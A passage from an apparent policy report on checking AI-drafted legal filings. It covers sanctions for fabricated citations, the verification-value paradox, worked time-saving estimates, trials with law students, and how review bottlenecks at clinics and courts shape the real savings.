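Sanctions give lawyers a reason to check AI drafts and firms a reason to require those checks. Arnold & Porter's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) says that firms in California will normally share responsibility when their lawyers break the citation rule. A partner who may have to pay for an associate's mistake has good reason to pay for a second reader. Published decisions also name the lawyers, and many probably fear the publicity more than the fine.

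Some judges think smaller penalties have failed. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 Indiana decision: "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". They also consider sanctions reactive and unevenly applied. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, describes a "growing epidemic" of AI-tainted filings by lawyers.

Courts respond very differently to defective citations. On August 14, 2026, the Fifth Circuit decided *Guerra Quezada v. United States*, in which the briefs attributed a passage to the Supreme Court that the judges could not find in any opinion. The judges treated some of the claims as forfeited, partly because of the defective citations, but took no action against the lawyer. On the same day, an Arizona appeals court struck out an apparently false quotation in *Boettcher v. Boettcher* and declined to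 impose sanctions. According to ComplexDiscovery, neither court attributed the errors to AI in its opinion. In *Flycatcher*, the client lost the whole case, but that lawyer had repeated his conduct and acted in bad faith.

A lawyer's own estimate of the risk may matter more than the size of the penalty. Suppose she thinks her brief has a 1% chance of containing a false citation, that someone would notice it half the time, and that the fine would be $5,000, as in *Mata*. Her expected fine is $25. If she knew the chance was 87%, as in the unreviewed brief above, it would be $2,175. Telling her how often her tool invents cases might therefore give her much more reason to check than doubling the fine would. This calculation leaves out damage to her reputation, which could matter far more than the fine.

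Nagin (2013) concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of punishment. Courts could raise that certainty by running every filing through a citation lookup on arrival. Liu and colleagues favour automated verification, along with public access to legal data and guidance for people without lawyers. A lookup would mainly catch fabricated cases, so lawyers might learn to remove those but still leave in real cases that are misrepresented.

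The details of a sanctions rule can also weaken its effect. Under California's statute, a lawyer generally has 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged paper before the court may impose sanctions under that section. This encourages prompt correction, which was missing in *Mata*, but it also lets a lawyer file an unchecked brief and correct it only if the opponent complains. The Texas proposal would require judges to impose lesser sanctions before the harshest ones, or explain why lesser ones would not be enough.

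The number of known cases can't show whether these review processes work. Suppose lawyers and litigants file 10,000 AI-drafted papers one year and 20,000 the next, while the share containing a false citation falls from 2% to 1.5%. The number of filings with false citations rises from 200 to 300 even though checking has improved. Liu and colleagues expect a similar pattern because cheaper drafting is likely to increase the number of filings. A falling count, like Charlotin's in 2026, is just as ambiguous because better models or fear of sanctions could explain it.

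A better test would check every citation in random samples of briefs from courts that adopted a rule and from similar courts that did not, both before and after the change. Florida and California would be interesting to compare because Florida ended its local disclosure orders in June 2026 and California will require disclosure from January 2027. To separate the effect of the rules from that of better AI, researchers would also need to know which briefs lawyers drafted with AI, and a disclosure requirement would help with that only if lawyers obeyed it.

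## Does checking use up the time that AI drafting saves?

Reading every cited opinion, recording the results and sending late edits back to the reviewer all take time. If these steps take as much time as AI drafting saves, the office gains little from using AI. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that this will often happen.

### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, concludes that lawyers must "exhaustively verify anything an AI model produces" in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, a commentary on his paper. He reasons that a generative AI model reproduces patterns from its training text and has no built-in connection to the facts, and that its users cannot see how it reached an answer. He adds that lawyers have strict duties of honesty and integrity and must not mislead a court.

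Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes Yuvaraj's definition of net value: the time, salaries and other resources that AI saves, minus the cost of checking its output by hand for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Yuvaraj expects this cost to rise along with the savings, because as lawyers trust AI with more work, its mistakes cost clients more and checking becomes more important. He concludes that the net value will often be negligible, and that automated checkers will not change this because they may have the same flaws.

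He applies the argument to research, drafting and document review, the tasks that AI products are advertised as automating. Others distinguish more between tasks. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as a light burden for low-stakes tasks and a heavy one for core legal work. Ramirez (2025), in *The paradox of the value of verification*, a post on a Spanish bar website, expects the burden to grow as tasks become more complex.

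Yuvaraj rightly calls the paradox a hypothesis, because a strict duty to check does not determine how long checking takes. A lawyer must get both a hearing date and the holding of a 60-page opinion right, but she can confirm the date in seconds. The lack of transparency also matters less for citations than he suggests, because a reviewer can read the cited decision without knowing why the model cited it. It matters more when AI has sorted 10,000 documents and nobody can explain why it set one aside.

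Yuvaraj's standard of exhaustive verification is also stricter than the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, which allows sample checks for tasks such as summarising contracts. But American judges demand something close to his standard for court filings.

### The reply in Slaw

The fullest reply to the paper is *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, on the Canadian legal website Slaw. Its main criticism is that the paper has no timings or studies of practitioners to support its claim about costs. It also points out that lawyers have always checked junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that a firm can use AI for some parts of a case even if it is useless for research. The critic thinks a first draft of "say 60% quality" would still save time because editing is faster than writing from a blank page.

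The criticism about evidence is fair, but the 60% draft is also an assumption. It is more plausible for a contract with clumsy clauses than for a brief in which some holdings are wrong and the reader does not know which.

The reply also dismisses tests of general chatbots, on the ground that lawyers should not use them for legal research. A reader commented that many lawyers do so anyway, and that it can take a long time to establish that a case does not exist, a problem that textbooks and citators do not create. A firm can limit the time lost by deleting any case that a proper search does not find. But if the argument needed the case, someone has to research the point by hand, which is the work that AI was supposed to save.

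### The balance as a formula

For a single document, the time saved is:

saving = H − (P + V + R)

H is the time it takes to research, write and check the document by hand. P is the time spent prompting the AI system, V the time spent verifying the draft, and R the time spent fixing the errors found.

H should include the reading that a careful lawyer does anyway. When she researches a brief herself, she normally reads each decision before she cites it. AI can save her much of the searching and writing, but she still has to read the decisions and also check for invented cases and quotations. So the saving is likely to be small when most of the work was reading.

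The critic in Slaw says that many litigators have never read the cases they cite. Drafting with AI and checking the result properly may well take these litigators longer than their old method. The extra time would be a poor argument against AI, because their old method did not meet the standard for checking either.

In an example from the Above the Law article, an AI system does 10 hours of a lawyer's research and returns 25 citations. The article suggests that checking them could take eight hours or more, and eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation. If prompting and repairs take another hour in total, the lawyer breaks even at just under 22 minutes per citation. At 10 minutes each she saves almost five hours, and at 30 minutes each she loses three and a half. Whether she saves time therefore depends on how long the opinions are and how many of them she already knows.

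AI drafting can also raise an office's costs even when it saves time. Suppose it saves an associate five hours at $300 an hour, but a partner spends two extra hours on the draft at $800 an hour. The work takes three fewer hours but costs $100 more.

Lawyers can choose tasks that are easy to verify. Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification burdensome: decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts she can verify, verify everything even if that means redoing the work, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. Yuvaraj's conclusion is strongest for a lawyer who has to verify everything. A lawyer can avoid much of the problem by using AI only for parts she can easily verify, such as a chronology with links to the exhibits. Accepting the remaining risk is a poor choice for citations in a court filing, since she can check those by opening the cases.

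### Times measured in trials

The best measurements come from trials in which law students had to hand in finished work, so their times include any checking they did. In summer 2023, Choi and colleagues trained 60 Minnesota law students for several hours, then gave them four drafting tasks to do with or without GPT-4. Students using GPT-4 took 24.1% less time on a complaint, 32.1% less on a contract, 21.1% less on a section of an employee handbook and 11.8% less on a client memo. The saving was roughly the same for fast and slow workers.

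In the later Minnesota and Michigan trial, Schwarcz and colleagues found productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. If the quality of the work had stayed the same, a 50% gain would mean finishing in a third less time, and a 130% gain in about 57% less. But quality also rose, so some of the gain may reflect better work rather than time saved.

Both trials are evidence against the claim that checking generally uses up the time saved, and the variation in savings between tasks supports Slaw's critic. But the students decided how much to check, and some handed in work containing hallucinations. A lawyer who signs a filing would have to do the checking they skipped. A saving of 11.8% on a memo that takes four hours without AI is 28 minutes, and she could easily spend that long reading one or two opinions that a student had not opened. The measured savings are probably too high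 for court filings and more accurate for contracts and handbooks, which cite few cases.

A trial that measures both speed and accuracy can show whether people worked faster by checking less. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 66 law students. The students reviewed debt collection cases in which a company that had bought the debt asked the court for judgment because the defendant had not responded. For each legal requirement, an AI assistant recommended an answer and highlighted the supporting passages in the original filings. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents.

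Worledge and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A reader can check a highlighted sentence in place but has to go back to the whole document to check a summary. The students were reviewing filings, not AI drafts, so the result does not give a value for V, but it suggests that V depends on how the software presents its evidence.

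J.J. Prescott, who worked on the Minnesota and Michigan trial, told Michigan's law school magazine, Law Quadrangle (2025), that he hopes firms will now evaluate AI's effectiveness in real work. A firm could do this by timing prompting, checking and correction separately on a sample of documents, then having someone else recheck the documents for remaining errors. If it recorded only total hours, it could mistake skipped checks for efficiency.

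### How much an accommodation letter saves

AI drafting seems more likely to save time on letters from legal clinics because they cite little law. In Stanford Legal Design Lab's *A prototype report on an AI-Powered Drafting of Reasonable Accommodation Demand Letters* (2025), students estimated that a lawyer needs two to three hours to write such a letter from scratch and perhaps 15 minutes to review and edit an AI draft. They estimated that AI would save 1.5 to 2.5 hours of staff time per client, which leaves about half an hour of work for each letter.

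A year later, Hagan and Al Haider reported that lawyers at the partner organisation spent 30 to 60 minutes drafting one. The estimated saving depends heavily on which figure is right:

| Time to write by hand | Saved if AI leaves 15 minutes of work | Saved if AI leaves 30 minutes of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 165 minutes (92%) | 150 minutes (83%) |
| 2 hours | 105 minutes (88%) | 90 minutes (75%) |
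| 1 hour | 45 minutes (75%) | 30 minutes (50%) |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes (50%) | Nothing |

The 2025 students timed their chatbot but compared it with an estimate of how long a person takes. Neither report describes anyone timing a lawyer. The two figures may also cover different tasks, such as writing from scratch in one case and adapting a template in the other.

With the lower figure, a careful check can use up all the time saved. A lawyer has to read the interview transcript or call Ms. D. to notice that her letter omits her dog. If that adds 15 minutes to a 15-minute review, the lawyer could have written the letter in the same time.

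If tenants previously wrote their own letters from a template, a clinic should not expect AI drafting to free any of the lawyer's time. A lawyer who used to spend five minutes looking over such a letter, or never saw it, will spend more time on it if she now has to review an AI draft properly. The clinic would still have a good reason to use the tool, since the tenant gets a better letter and does not have to write it.

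### From ten clients to a hundred

Stanford Legal Design Lab's *New Tech-Powered Ways to Get People Legal Help* describes a much larger change, in which an AI system would interview clients and draft their court papers before they came to a clinic. A lawyer would then spend 20 minutes reviewing and adapting the papers with each client, instead of two hours drafting them. The lab suggests that a clinic now serving 10 people in four hours could serve 50 to 100.

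Ten clients at two hours each need 20 hours of lawyer time, so a four-hour clinic needs five lawyers. At 20 minutes per client and with no breaks, those five could see 60 people. The lower end of the range, 50 clients, is therefore feasible, at 24 minutes each. But 100 clients would get only 12 minutes each, and the clinic would need eight or nine lawyers to give each client 20 minutes.

In those 12 minutes, the lawyer has to read the draft, compare it with the client's documents, correct it and explain what happens next. She also has to ask about anything the software missed, which is probably the easiest step to skip because the draft doesn't show what is missing.

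The lab illustrates its idea with a fictional clinic in Pine County, Minnesota, where two lawyers and a paralegal go from helping 12 to 15 tenants a month to 70 on one Friday. The paralegal confirms the facts with each tenant, and a lawyer reviews and signs off on the answer to the eviction claim. Even if the clinic stayed open for eight hours, the paralegal would have less than seven minutes per tenant and each lawyer less than 14. If a lawyer spent 20 minutes on each tenant, the two lawyers would each have to work for almost 12 hours without a break.

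### When review is the bottleneck

The lab recognises that lawyers' review would replace drafting as the bottleneck, and welcomes this because review is where lawyers' judgment matters. But if a clinic produces more drafts than its lawyers can check, they will be tempted to shorten each check, because nobody wants to turn away a tenant facing an eviction deadline.

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County already checks documents under time pressure. According to Worledge and colleagues, its staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. The court's research attorneys have an average of about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average about 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had defects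 that should have reduced the award, and 32% had errors that the company that sued should have had to correct before judgment.

The audit did not compare quick reviews with slow ones, so it does not prove that the short reviews, which averaged four minutes, caused the errors. But the law students who checked the same files for the researchers took an average of 14.1 minutes per file. At that pace, checking 30,000 cases a year would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000.

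According to Hagan and Al Haider, the students on the Stanford team behind the eviction-notice checker preferred a five-minute tool with 70% accuracy, plus five minutes of lawyer review, to a 20-minute tool with 90% accuracy, "because a fast human catches the errors". Whether the faster tool is better depends on how many errors the lawyer catches, as it does in the team's comparison of 70% and 95% accuracy. If she caught only a third, as doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages did at best, 20 of every 100 notices would still get a wrong result, compared with 10 from the slower tool.

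The faster process would also let the clinic handle 200 notices in the time the slower one took for 100. The clinic would then give 160 tenants a correct result instead of 90, and 40 a wrong one instead of 10. It might reasonably accept the additional wrong results if a missed defect only left a tenant where she would have been without help, but it should not if a wrong result could lead her to give up a good defence.

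Faster drafting may also increase the total amount of checking. People may use more of a resource when it becomes more efficient to use, and *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) applies this old observation to legal work. If AI halves the staff time per letter and a clinic then sends three times as many letters, its staff will spend 50% more time on letters. The clinic will help more tenants, but its supervising lawyer will have more letters to check.

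### Who pays when filers skip the check

The formula counts only the time of the office that writes the document. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, argues that people usually judge AI's productivity this way and so leave out the judges, clients and colleagues who have to check or correct poor output. In court, a lawyer who does not verify a brief saves all of V, but his opponent then has to look up the cases and tell the judge, who has to look them up again and may have to hold a hearing.

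Courts sometimes make the filer pay the opponent, as in *Flycatcher*, where the lawyer owed almost $39,000. But an opponent who fails to check may recover nothing. Verma points to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court refused to award sanctions money to the opposing lawyers, who had not told the court about the fabricated citations and seemed to have learned of them only when the court raised them. The refusal gives lawyers a reason to check each other's briefs, but a client may then have to pay for checking two sets of citations.

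In many cases no opposing lawyer checks the filing. Only 6% of defendants respond to debt collection cases in the Los Angeles court, so its research attorneys are usually the only people who check the company's papers. Worledge and colleagues warn that companies may use AI to file such cases at higher rates. If filings rise and the court's staff does not grow, each case will get even less than four minutes, and defendants will owe money under judgments that the court would have refused or reduced if its staff had caught the errors.

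People who use AI because they have no lawyer have to do the checking themselves. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyses 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 community reactions. Most of the accounts don't mention any verification, though some of these people may have checked without saying so. A minority of users compared the answers of several AI models, and some asked other Reddit users before they acted. Comparing models is a weak check because different models can make the same mistake. Asking Reddit users also has limits, because they have not seen the person's documents.
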